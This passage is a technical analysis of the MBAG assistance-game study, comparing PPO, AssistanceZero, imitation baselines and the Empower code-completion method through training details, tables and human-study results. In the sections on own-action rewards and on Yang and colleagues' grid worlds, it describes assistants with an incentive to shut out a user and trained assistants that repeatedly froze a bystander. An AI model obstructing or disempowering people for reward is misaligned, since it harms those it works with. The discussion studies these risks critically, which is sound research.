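In MBAG, researchers know the blueprint, so a program can calculate the reward for every action without raters, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the assistant on that reward. Laidlaw and colleagues ran this baseline with PPO. Like AssistanceZero, PPO trains the assistant to respond well to a fixed simulated user, so a comparison between them tests the training algorithm rather than the idea of an assistance game.

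### PPO in MBAG

For each training episode, the program picks a house from the training set. A simulated user, which imitates recordings of people, starts building it while the assistant acts alongside. PPO collects 64 steps of play from each of 256 copies of the game. It then estimates each action's advantage from the rewards that followed and a learned value estimate, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To stop one noisy batch from changing the policy too much, PPO maximises

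$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage and $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Once $\rho$ has moved 20% in the direction that $\hat A$ favours, moving it further brings no benefit.

When Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO to build alone with the blueprint visible, it completed 96% of the house within five minutes on average, compared with 42% for people. As an assistant that couldn't see the blueprint, it contributed nothing. The table gives averages over the test houses. "Memory" means LSTM layers, which carry information forward from earlier steps. Each PPO variant includes the changes in the rows above it.

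| Assistant | House completed | User's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| + reward for its own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| + extra loss for placing the right block | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

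With AssistanceZero, the simulated user took 42 fewer actions than it did alone, and the share of the house completed rose by nine percentage points. The best PPO assistant saved the user nine actions.

### Why PPO stopped building

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noise in the reward, which they attribute to the user's actions, uncertainty about the goal, and the length of the task.

The user's actions could add enough noise to the shared reward to make the benefit of a helpful action much harder to detect. In MBAG, placing the earlier block, which has a 60% chance of being right, is worth 0.2 on average, but each attempt earns either +1 or −1. Even if nothing else varied, it would take about 90 attempts to establish at 95% confidence that placing the block beats waiting. The simulated user also takes about 200 building actions in an episode of up to 1,500 steps. If the user has a 2 in 15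 chance of placing a correct block at each step, the discounted total of those blocks has a standard deviation of about 1.1, more than five times the 0.2 gain that PPO must detect. With this added variation, reaching the same confidence takes about 320 attempts at placing and 320 at waiting.

PPO's settings reduce this somewhat by halving the weight on observed rewards about every seven steps into the future and relying more on the learned value estimate. If that estimate added no noise of its own, about 210 attempts of each kind would be enough.

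Uncertainty about the goal causes a different problem. A block is worth placing only if the assistant is more than 50% sure it is correct, and an untrained assistant knows nothing about houses. If one in ten of its blocks were right, each would reduce the reward by 0.8 on average. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO's clearest early signal is therefore that placing and breaking blocks tends to be a mistake, so the assistant learns to do little of either. It then has few chances to learn which blocks are right. They report that PPO assistants trained on the shared reward either waited and moved around or kept placing and breaking the same block, which makes the rewards almost cancel.

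*MindZero* (2026) describes a similar problem in a small grid world where a helper has to infer which two blocks a person wants to put together. The helper is of little use if it waits too long, but it can incur large penalties if it commits early to the wrong goal.

Task length is a weak explanation for the noise. The first 60 steps carry about 95% of the discounted weight, so doubling the episode length would hardly change the noise.

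There is also evidence that a shared reward isn't always a serious obstacle. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, compared shared and individual rewards in a coordination task with varying numbers of agents. Shared rewards worked well with few agents but badly with many, because each additional agent adds noise. MBAG has only two agents. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) found that team rewards in the video game Space Invaders did no harm to algorithms that treat the other players as part of the environment, which is how PPO treats the user in MBAG.

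The hidden goal therefore seems to be the larger problem. PPO builds well when it can see the blueprint, and removing the user's actions from the reward barely helped an assistant that couldn't see it. However, the PPO builder that saw the blueprint worked alone, so its success doesn't completely separate the two causes. A PPO assistant that worked with the user and could see the blueprint would separate them, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't report one.

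### Changing one part of PPO at a time

Laidlaw and colleagues tested 21 configurations of PPO, switching several components on and off. The best one had no memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and used a "block-placing loss". This loss compares the type of block the assistant places with the type in the blueprint at that location, and it fades out over the first two million steps. It lets the assistant learn which block would have been right, when the reward alone would show only that its choice was wrong.

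| Change to the best PPO configuration | House completed | User's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Add memory | 70.9% | 200 | 0.0% |
| Use the shared reward | 70.9% | 200 | 0.3% |
| Remove the block-placing loss | 71.6% | 201 | 0.0% |
| Add a goal-prediction loss | 71.5% | 191 | 2.8% |
| Add a goal-prediction loss, remove the entropy bonus | 62.4% | 206 | −14.4% |

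The fourth row appears to describe the same configuration as the 3.5% result in the main comparison, but the results differ. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain why. The difference may come from separate training runs, in which case gaps of three or four points between PPO variants mean little.

The entropy bonus rewards the policy for being unpredictable, so the assistant keeps trying different actions. When training used the goal-prediction loss but no entropy bonus, the assistant did so much damage that the pair finished less of the house than the user did alone.

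The goal-prediction loss trains the PPO network to predict the blueprint, as AssistanceZero trains its own network to do, but the PPO assistant did no better with it. Learning to predict the blueprint is therefore not enough by itself to explain AssistanceZero's success. AssistanceZero uses its prediction to calculate the value of actions, whereas nothing in PPO forces the choice of actions to depend on the prediction.

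### Rewarding only the assistant's own actions

MBAG's reward is the sum of a part that depends on the user's action and a part that depends on the assistant's:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = R^H(s, a^H; \theta) + R^R(s, a^R; \theta).$$

An own-action reward keeps only $R^R$. In the earlier calculation, this cuts the number of attempts needed to learn that placing the block is worthwhile from about 320 back to about 90. In practice, the benefit was inconsistent. Across ten pairs of PPO configurations that differed only in their reward, the assistant built more with the own-action reward in seven pairs, less in two, and the same amount in one. The differences ranged from a gain of 6.9 percentage points to a loss of 11.8.

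Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training on this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the user from acting so that it can act instead. For example, suppose a house needs ten more blocks and each player can place one per step. If they work together, they finish in five steps. Alternatively, the assistant can use its first step to place a block that shuts the user out, while the user places one correct block. The assistant then places the other nine itself and removes the barrier at step 11. With a discount factor of 0.95, this reward is higher if the assistant shuts the user out, even though the shared reward is higher if they work together.

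| What the assistant does | Own-action reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Builds alongside the user | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Shuts the user out and builds the rest | 6.6 | 7.6 |

In MBAG, the user could break the barrier, so this trick would rarely work as well. But the assistant could also get in the way without one. It could keep taking the blocks the user was about to place, because they are close by, when starting on the far wall would be more useful. The own-action reward would also not count the user's three extra blocks in the earlier ground-clearing example.

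Laidlaw and colleagues don't report that any PPO assistant obstructed the user. The results for the best one show no sign of obstruction, since the house was slightly more complete and the user did slightly less work. But an assistant that builds 7% of a house may be too weak to exploit the incentive.

Stronger assistants sometimes obstruct people their reward leaves out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train assistants in small grid worlds with a user and a bystander, and rewarded them only for helping the user. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened over the next three steps, compared with when the assistant moved at random. In one version, the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. When this assistant's reward depended on the goal it had inferred for the user, the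 bystander lost influence in 96% of layouts. In one layout with an especially severe loss, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user.

When the assistant was instead rewarded for increasing the user's influence over what happened next, the figure was 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its reward calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random. In MBAG, the assistant can't freeze anyone, and the person at risk would be the user rather than a bystander. The study is still evidence that an assistant can learn to obstruct someone without any reward for doing so.

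Other methods try to reduce the noise without ignoring the assistant's effect on its partner. Le and Ta count a partner's reward only from the first moment the agent's action could have affected it. In a foraging game, this raised one algorithm's average score to 0.89, from 0.68 with the shared reward and 0.66 with individual rewards. These averages exclude the best and worst quarters of the results. The method would help less in MBAG, where the user sees every block at once and can respond on the next step. It could leave out only the user's reward in the current step, which would remove about a tenth of the variance the user adds in the earlier example. *COSAC* (2026) credits each agent for its direct contribution and for its effect on the agents who act after it, but it is for teams whose members take turns.

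*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) uses a form of counterfactual credit that compares the team's reward with what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently. This worked well in two cooperative games when the true reward function was known, as it is in MBAG. But if researchers made this comparison separately at each step in MBAG, the user's contribution to the reward would cancel out, leaving only the assistant's, so the assistant would still have an incentive to take over the user's work.

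### How AssistanceZero chooses an action

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. The search requires the next state and reward for each move. An MBAG assistant has neither, because the next state depends on what the user does and the reward depends on a blueprint the assistant can't see.

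AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. A neural network reads the history $h$ and produces four outputs, called heads:

- the policy head suggests which assistant actions are worth trying;
- the value head estimates the future reward from this point;
- the goal head gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- the user-action head gives the probability of each action the user might take next.

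The goal head replaces a list of $10^{400}$ possible houses with 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of the 1,100 locations. It treats the locations separately, so it can't represent the belief that a wall is the same height throughout, either three blocks or four. This matters less than it might seem because each building action changes one block, so its expected reward depends only on the probabilities at that location. If the simulated user adds a fourth block at one end of the wall, the network can revise its predictions for the rest.

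Before each action in training, the assistant runs 100 simulations. Each one works as follows:

1. Starting from the current history, choose the assistant action that maximises $$Q(h, a^R) + c\,\pi^{\phi}(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}.$$ Here $Q$ is the action's average value in the simulations so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\pi^{\phi}$ is the policy head's probability, $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action, and $c$ is 1.
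2. Sample a user action from the user-action head.
3. Work out the next state from the rules of the game, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. Repeat these steps until the simulation reaches a history that the search has not visited, then run the network on it to get new predictions and a value estimate.
5. Add up the discounted rewards along the way and the final value estimate, and use the total to update $Q$ for each assistant action in the simulation.

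The formula in step 1 lets the search try actions to which the policy head assigns a low probability. Suppose the policy head assigns a probability of 0.8 to waiting and 0.2 to placing a block. After nine simulations, the search has tried waiting eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and placing once, with a value of 0.6. Waiting scores $0.5 + 0.8 \times 3/9 = 0.77$ and placing scores $0.6 + 0.2 \times 3/2 = 0.90$, so the search tries placing next.

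After the last simulation, the assistant picks an action with probability proportional to $N^{1.5}$. If placing received 75 of the 100 simulations and waiting received 25, the assistant would place the block about 84% of the time.

### Which belief to use for which player

To estimate the reward in step 3, the search could use the goal head's predictions from before or after the simulated user acts. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend using both:

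$$\hat R = \sum_{\theta} \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R^H(s, a^H; \theta) + \sum_{\theta} \hat p(\theta \mid h)\, R^R(s, a^R; \theta),$$

where $h$ is the history before the two players act and $h'$ is the history afterwards.

The user's part needs the later belief because the user's action is evidence about the goal. Suppose the assistant gives a 10% chance that stone belongs in a certain place, and the simulated user then puts stone there. Under the earlier belief, this placement would be worth $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, which treats it as a probable mistake. But users mostly place blocks they want, so the probability should rise sharply. If it rises to 95%, the placement is worth $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$.

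The assistant's part can use the earlier belief because the assistant chooses its action from $h$ alone, so its choice adds no evidence about the goal. The later belief would give the same answer on average but with more noise. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure about the block, and the user's simultaneous action reveals the goal. The later belief then gives the block a score of +1 in 60% of simulations and −1 in the rest. After 20 simulations, the standard error of the average is about 0.22, which is larger than the true value of 0.2. With the earlier belief, every simulation gives 0.2.

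PPO learns from the actual result, +1 or −1, and has to average over many episodes to find the same 0.2. AssistanceZero can calculate it immediately if the goal head's 60% estimate is accurate.

### How AssistanceZero learns

The network trains on all four outputs at once. With the weights that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the loss for a sequence of $n$ steps is

$$\begin{aligned} L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\, & D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{MCTS}}_t \,\|\, \pi^{\phi}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + 0.01\,\big(\hat V(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - 3\log \hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \\ & + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \log \hat p(a^H_t \mid h_t)\Big]. \end{aligned}$$

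The first term moves the policy head towards the search's choices, $\pi^{\text{MCTS}}_t$. The second moves the value head towards the discounted reward that followed, $G_t$. The third and fifth encourage accurate predictions of the blueprint and the user's action.

The fourth term discourages the goal head from drifting from $\hat p_t$, its prediction when the assistant originally played that step. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. One likely reason is that training covers few houses at a time. The 256 games run in parallel, and each contributes only 64 steps before the network updates, so a full-length episode stays on the same house for about 23 rounds of training. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 30 during training.

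AssistanceZero can also escape the inaction that PPO got stuck in. Even if the assistant places no blocks, the user keeps building and the blueprint still provides a training label, so the goal head and user-action head continue to improve. Once the goal head gives a block a probability above 50%, the search can find that placing it raises the expected reward, and the policy head learns from the search. This explanation is consistent with the results, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test it by removing search from training.

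They did test two other changes in a separate set of runs, in which the full method built 25.2% of the house. Without the fourth term in the loss, the share was 18.1%, though the margins of error, about five points each way, overlap. Without memory, the share was −0.6%. The network's input includes which player last changed each location, but that was evidently not enough history for AssistanceZero. PPO assistants did no better with memory, perhaps because they never learned to use it.

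At test time, AssistanceZero built 27.0% of the house when it searched with 20 simulations before each action and 27.3% when it acted on the policy head alone. Its advantage over PPO therefore doesn't come from extra computation during the test, though it may come from extra computation during training.

### Whether the comparison is even

The published settings imply quite different training budgets.

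| | PPO | AssistanceZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 300 | 500 |
| Steps of play | 4.9 million | 8.2 million |
| Steps used in updates, counting repeats | 14.7 million | 32.8 million |
| Simulations before each action | none | 100 |
| Network evaluations to choose actions | about 5 million | about 820 million |

AssistanceZero had about 1.7 times as much experience of the game as PPO, which seems unlikely to account for the difference between 7.2% and 27.0%. The difference in computation is far larger. MBAG runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft, so extra play would have taken fairly little computation, and a PPO assistant given as much computation as AssistanceZero could have played for much longer. It is hard to judge whether it would have improved without seeing learning curves. By two million steps, PPO's block-placing loss had faded out and its entropy bonus was low, and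 the assistant still built very little after nearly three million more steps.

It is slightly uncertain how much training AssistanceZero received. The instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, the code package that accompanies the study, refer to the released assistant as checkpoint 2,000, but the published settings list 500 rounds. If the checkpoint number counts rounds, the released assistant had four times as much training as the settings list, but the instructions don't explain the numbering. They also include no command for training the PPO assistant, which makes that baseline harder for other researchers to extend.

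PPO had the advantage in tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues report far more variants of PPO than of AssistanceZero, and choosing the best of many results on the test houses makes PPO look slightly better than it is. But the variants mostly add or remove components, and none of them uses longer training or a different learning rate.

PPO needs only a reward, while AssistanceZero needs the goal itself as a training label, in a form that a network can predict. A blueprint is easy to predict one block at a time. For a coding assistant, developers could run hidden tests to calculate PPO's reward, but the tests themselves might be much harder for a network to predict. PPO could therefore be more practical in some settings, even though it failed in MBAG.

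Laidlaw and colleagues compared PPO with AssistanceZero using only the simulated user from the main results table. They left PPO out of the later comparison with SFT, which used a more capable simulated user, and out of the study with human participants. They don't mention pretraining the PPO assistant, although chat assistants go through pretraining and SFT before reinforcement learning. An MBAG assistant that already placed blocks when confident would be less likely to learn early on that building is a mistake, and they had trained such an assistant by imitation.

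## Imitation baselines: predicting the user, copying a helper, completing the predictable

Laidlaw and colleagues trained two assistants by imitation. One predicts the user's next action and takes it, and the other copies an experienced player who helped people build. Neither learns from the reward, so the noise that hampered PPO doesn't affect them. Training them requires recordings of suitable behaviour instead of someone to judge whether each action was good.

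Both use behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded actions. If a person took action $a_t$ after history $h_t$, training adjusts the network $\pi^{\phi}$ to make that action more likely, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi^{\phi}(a_t \mid h_t).$$

This loss gives every recorded action the same weight. If the network assigns the recorded action a probability of 10%, the loss is the same whether the action was stepping left or placing a block that the rest of the roof depends on.

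### Predicting the user

Some coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot in its original form, continue whatever a programmer has typed. To build an equivalent for MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues had a simulated user, trained on 18 recordings of five people, build 10,000 houses from the training set. They then removed the blueprints from the data and trained a new network to predict the simulated user's next action. Without a blueprint, the network has to learn how a partly built house usually continues. The data contain up to 15 million steps, nearly twice as many as AssistanceZero played. They are less varied than the number of steps suggests, because all the building habits come from the same 18 recordings.

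To turn this predictor into an assistant, they sampled its actions at a temperature of 0.3. This means raising each probability to the power $1/0.3$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Doing so favours the most likely actions. If the network gives an 80% chance that the user will place a certain block and a 20% chance that they will wait, the assistant places the block 99% of the time. They intended the assistant to act when it was confident about the user's next action and otherwise do nothing.

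A house can be predictable even when the user's next action isn't. Suppose a wall clearly needs ten more blocks, which the user might place in any order. The network gives each block a probability of 8% and waiting 20%. At a temperature of 0.3, the assistant waits 68% of the time, even though all ten blocks are certain to be correct. AssistanceZero predicts the finished house as well as the user's next action, so it could predict that any of the ten would earn a point. Laidlaw and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it would account for how little the pretrained assistant built.

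A correct prediction can also be useless. If the user is working along the north wall, their most likely next action is to place the next block there. An assistant that tries to place the same block at the same time adds nothing. Starting on the south wall would help more, but someone building alone rarely leaves a half-finished wall to start another, so the network gives that action a low probability. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant should complement the user's actions, and learning to predict the user doesn't teach it to do that.

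The simulated user could also see the blueprint, so it never had a reason to wait for evidence or place a trial block. Sampling at a low temperature makes the assistant more cautious, but it can't train the assistant to seek missing information.

### Copying an expert helper

The SFT assistant copies a human who played the assistant's role. In nine of the 18 recordings, an experienced Minecraft player helped the user without seeing the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on this player's actions.

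The helper couldn't see the blueprint, so when they waited or guessed, they were relying on evidence that the assistant will also have. A helper who could see the blueprint would have placed the right block immediately, and a network copying them would learn to build without waiting for evidence.

Nine recordings don't provide much data. The published completion figures suggest that 1,500 steps correspond to about 20 minutes of play, so the recordings would contain around 13,500 helper actions at most. To get more training examples from them, Laidlaw and colleagues randomly swapped the block types in each recorded step, so the helper extending a stone wall might become the helper extending a glass one. This teaches the network that walls continue, but it removes any information about which materials belong where.

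The search over 540 settings varied the starting weights, the length of training, the learning rate and several other choices. The best setting kept most of the pretrained network but replaced its final layers, which turn the network's internal features into action probabilities. A possible explanation is that the network learned something useful about houses in pretraining, but that the user's choice of actions was a poor starting point for learning the helper's. The best setting also had the longest training (100 passes through the data) and the lowest learning rate in the search, so a better one may lie outside the range tested.

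### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains a network on recordings of what a person did, but the network then acts in situations it helped create. One mistake can lead to a situation the recordings don't cover, where another mistake is more likely.

Suppose an imitator has a probability $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is

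$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big],$$

which is roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$ when $\epsilon T$ is small. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, an episode of 1,500 steps will contain about 724 bad steps on average, compared with 1.5 if each mistake affected only one step. In a conversation of ten messages, with each message counted as one step, the worst case is about 0.05 bad messages. Long episodes therefore make imitation much riskier.

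A simulated user that predicts people's individual actions well evidently may not build well. Of the simulated users Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the one trained by behaviour cloning on all 18 recordings predicted individual actions most accurately. When it built alone, however, it completed only 17% of a house in five minutes and 71% in 20 minutes, while people completed 42% and 95%. The researchers suspect that errors compounded in the behaviour-cloned users. When they removed the user's previous action from this network's input, its predictions became much less accurate, yet it built slightly more in the first five minutes (22%).

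They don't say that the SFT assistant had the same problem, and there are reasons to expect the problem to be milder for it. The user can break a misplaced block, which returns the house to a more familiar state. The recordings probably also include some wrong guesses by the helper and the corrections that followed, since the helper couldn't see the blueprint.

A common remedy is to let the imitator play, ask the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report trying this with the SFT assistant. It would have taken more of the expert's time but could have produced a stronger baseline.

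### Results with a simulated user

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistants using a simulated user that combines imitation with planning and builds about as fast as people do.

| Assistant | House completed | User's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| SFT | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
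| AssistanceZero | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

The two imitators saved the user four or five actions, about the size of the margin of error. Copying the expert helper raised the assistant's share of the house by only 0.6 percentage points over pretraining. AssistanceZero saved the user 66 actions, more than a quarter of the total. The evidence that it led to more complete houses is weaker, because the margin of error on that measure extends almost down to the user's solo result. That margin is also much wider than the imitators', which suggests that AssistanceZero played fewer than the 1,000 episodes Laidlaw and colleagues report for each assistant, but the difference in user actions is far too large for a smaller sample to matter.

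The imitators seem to have failed mainly by doing too little. If the SFT assistant had kept making mistakes, its share would probably have been negative and the user would have had more work, as happened with the worst PPO assistant.

### The human study

A simulated user can have quirks that suit one assistant better than another, so Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistants with 16 people, each with a different house to build. After the practice attempt, participants built their house alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. According to the project's website, even the human player had never seen the houses. This player also couldn't see the blueprint and was not one of the paper's authors.

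This is a within-subject design, in which researchers compare each person's results under different conditions. It prevents a fast builder or an easy house from favouring one assistant, which is a real risk with only 16 people. But participants got to know their house better with every attempt, which would have helped any assistant that usually came last. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a Latin square, an arrangement in which every condition appears equally often in each position. Participants weren't told which assistant they had, or whether the three assistants were different.

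The table shows participants' average helpfulness ratings, out of 5.

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero clearly outperformed SFT and closed about 60% of the gap between SFT and the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, and said the SFT assistant wasn't helpful at all.

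Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05). This evidence is weaker than the ratings because the test was one-sided (a test for a reduction only), and Laidlaw and colleagues show the size of the reduction only in a chart. The test also compared AssistanceZero with no assistant, so it doesn't establish that people needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than with SFT.

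### Whether SFT had a fair chance

SFT had slightly more human data to learn from than AssistanceZero did. The most obvious objection to comparing them is that SFT was fine-tuned on nine recordings while AssistanceZero learned from millions of steps. Those steps came from a simulated user that Laidlaw and colleagues had built from 18 recordings. SFT's pretraining drew on the same 18, and SFT also learned from the helper's actions, which AssistanceZero never imitated.

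Given 18 recordings and a fast simulator, AssistanceZero produced a far better assistant than imitation did. This result doesn't show what SFT could do with several hundred recordings of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how SFT's performance changed with the number of recordings, which would have given some indication. Even if SFT kept improving with more recordings, expert players cost more than simulated ones, so a method that doesn't need experts has an advantage.

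Unlike AssistanceZero, the imitators never trained on the blueprints, although the researchers had one for each of the 10,000 pretraining houses. The researchers could have trained the pretrained network to predict the house, then had the assistant place any block within reach that the network rated more than 50% likely to be correct. This assistant would need neither reinforcement learning nor tree search. Comparing it with AssistanceZero would show how much of the improvement comes just from predicting the house, which none of the study's baselines measure.

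The choice of simulated users also favoured AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the SFT settings by how well the assistant performed with a simulated user that only imitates people and builds much more slowly than they do. They then scored the SFT assistant with the faster simulated user, which AssistanceZero had trained with throughout. Settings that work well with a slow builder may not be the best for a fast one.

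The human study largely removes this doubt. AssistanceZero had not worked with real people before, while the SFT assistant had learned from someone helping real people, so any advantage from familiarity should have gone to SFT. Participants still found AssistanceZero much more helpful.

The study can't settle the other objections, because participants played with the same SFT assistant, which had the same nine recordings and no training on blueprints. It also left out the pretrained assistant, so there is no evidence of how people would have rated that assistant.

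### Completing only what is predictable

The pretrained assistant acts when it is confident about the user's next action. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* turns a similar idea into a training method for code completion called Empower. The assistant still learns to write what the user would have written, but only the predictable part, so it should fill in routine code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

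The method is based on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later. Let $\ell_{1:n}$ be the program so far, $\ell^H_{n+1}$ the next token that the person writes, and $\ell^+$ some later text. Then the person's empowerment is

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the next token reveals about the later text, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. If the next token is almost certain, its entropy is close to zero, so the person has almost no influence over the program by writing it. The assistant can write it for them without taking away a meaningful choice.

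To create a training example, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point $n$ and trained the assistant to write the next $i^*$ tokens, where

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the probability that an untrained language model gives to the text. The rule selects the longest continuation whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$. In the simulated tests, $\eta$ was 0.32, which gives a threshold of about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.55, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

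The entropy bound implies that a predictable token can't give the person much influence, but an unpredictable token may also give them little. For example, a variable's name is often hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does, so the assistant may stop to let the programmer make a choice they don't care about.

The researchers compared Empower with SFT assistants that learned to continue the same programs for 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random length of up to 30. These are good baselines for the stopping rule because they differ from Empower only in how much of the continuation they learn to write. Other baselines used models without further training, with or without a cap on suggestion length. The "user" that the assistants imitated was a language model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The programs were its attempts at 4,138 programming problems, including the incorrect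 ones.

In the main simulation, Gemma 3 also played the programmer on 554 new problems. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test with each of three models as the assistant.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
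| SFT, 10 tokens | 6.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| SFT, 20 tokens | 7.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| None | 6.4% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| None, suggestions capped at 10 tokens | 6.4% | 9.0% | 6.2% |

Empower did much better than SFT with all three models, so it matters where a suggestion stops. SFT was hardly better than no training. The published results don't support the average improvement of 192% over an SFT baseline given in the paper's summary. The average across the three models is between about 88% and 117%, depending on the baseline and the simulated programmer, and the largest improvement for any one model is 191%.

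Acceptance rates are a poor guide to how much an assistant helps. With Llama, the simulated programmer accepted 65% of the untrained model's capped suggestions and 67% of Empower's, yet it solved nearly three times as many problems with Empower. The researchers therefore also scored the effort involved. A program that fails scores 0, and one that passes scores

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}.$$

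For example, a correct program scores 0.82 if the programmer reads 1,000 suggested tokens and writes 200. By this measure, Empower averaged 0.150 with Llama, and the 20-token SFT assistant averaged 0.057.

The simulation lacks the most basic baseline, the programmer working alone. Without it, the results show that Empower was better than the other assistants, but not that any of them helped. The simulated programmer also couldn't change code that was already in the program, so accepting one wrong line could ruin a solution, which favours an assistant that stops early. In MBAG, by contrast, the user can break a wrong block and carry on.

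The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a programming problem alone for up to 25 minutes, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.240).

| Measure | Empower | Comparison assistant |
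|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The comparison assistant was an untrained model with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. The study is therefore evidence that people prefer Empower to an untrained model, but it doesn't show that they would prefer it to SFT. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulation. With $\eta = 4$, a continuation could have a total probability as low as 6.25%, so the assistant that people liked had learned to write much less predictable text than the simulation's assistant.

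These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were about half as long on average. So people preferred the assistant that probably wrote less of their program. If the researchers had measured only the assistant's share of the finished work, as one of MBAG's measures does, Empower would have looked worse.

Empower's rule would be hard to apply directly in MBAG. A program is written in a fairly fixed order, so predicting the next few tokens also predicts the code. But someone building a wall can place the blocks in almost any order, so a rule based only on the user's next actions would often stop the assistant even when the finished wall was predictable. A version for MBAG would have to identify predictable parts of the house instead.

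### When empowering one person disempowers another

Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. Yang and colleagues, whose assistants froze bystanders in small grid worlds, also varied the assistant's abilities. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence, which they call disempowerment, in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
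|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be chance, but those in the last two are too large to be. Empowerment training therefore has a bystander problem, but training on an inferred goal, which is closer to an assistance game, was at least as bad in these tests. These rates count any loss of influence, however small, so rates near 50% are hard to interpret without knowing how much the bystander lost.

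Some of the harm in the worst layouts came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared. The assistant could have moved the box blocking the way out, but it gained nothing by doing so and left the box there. In another, an assistant trained to empower the user pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

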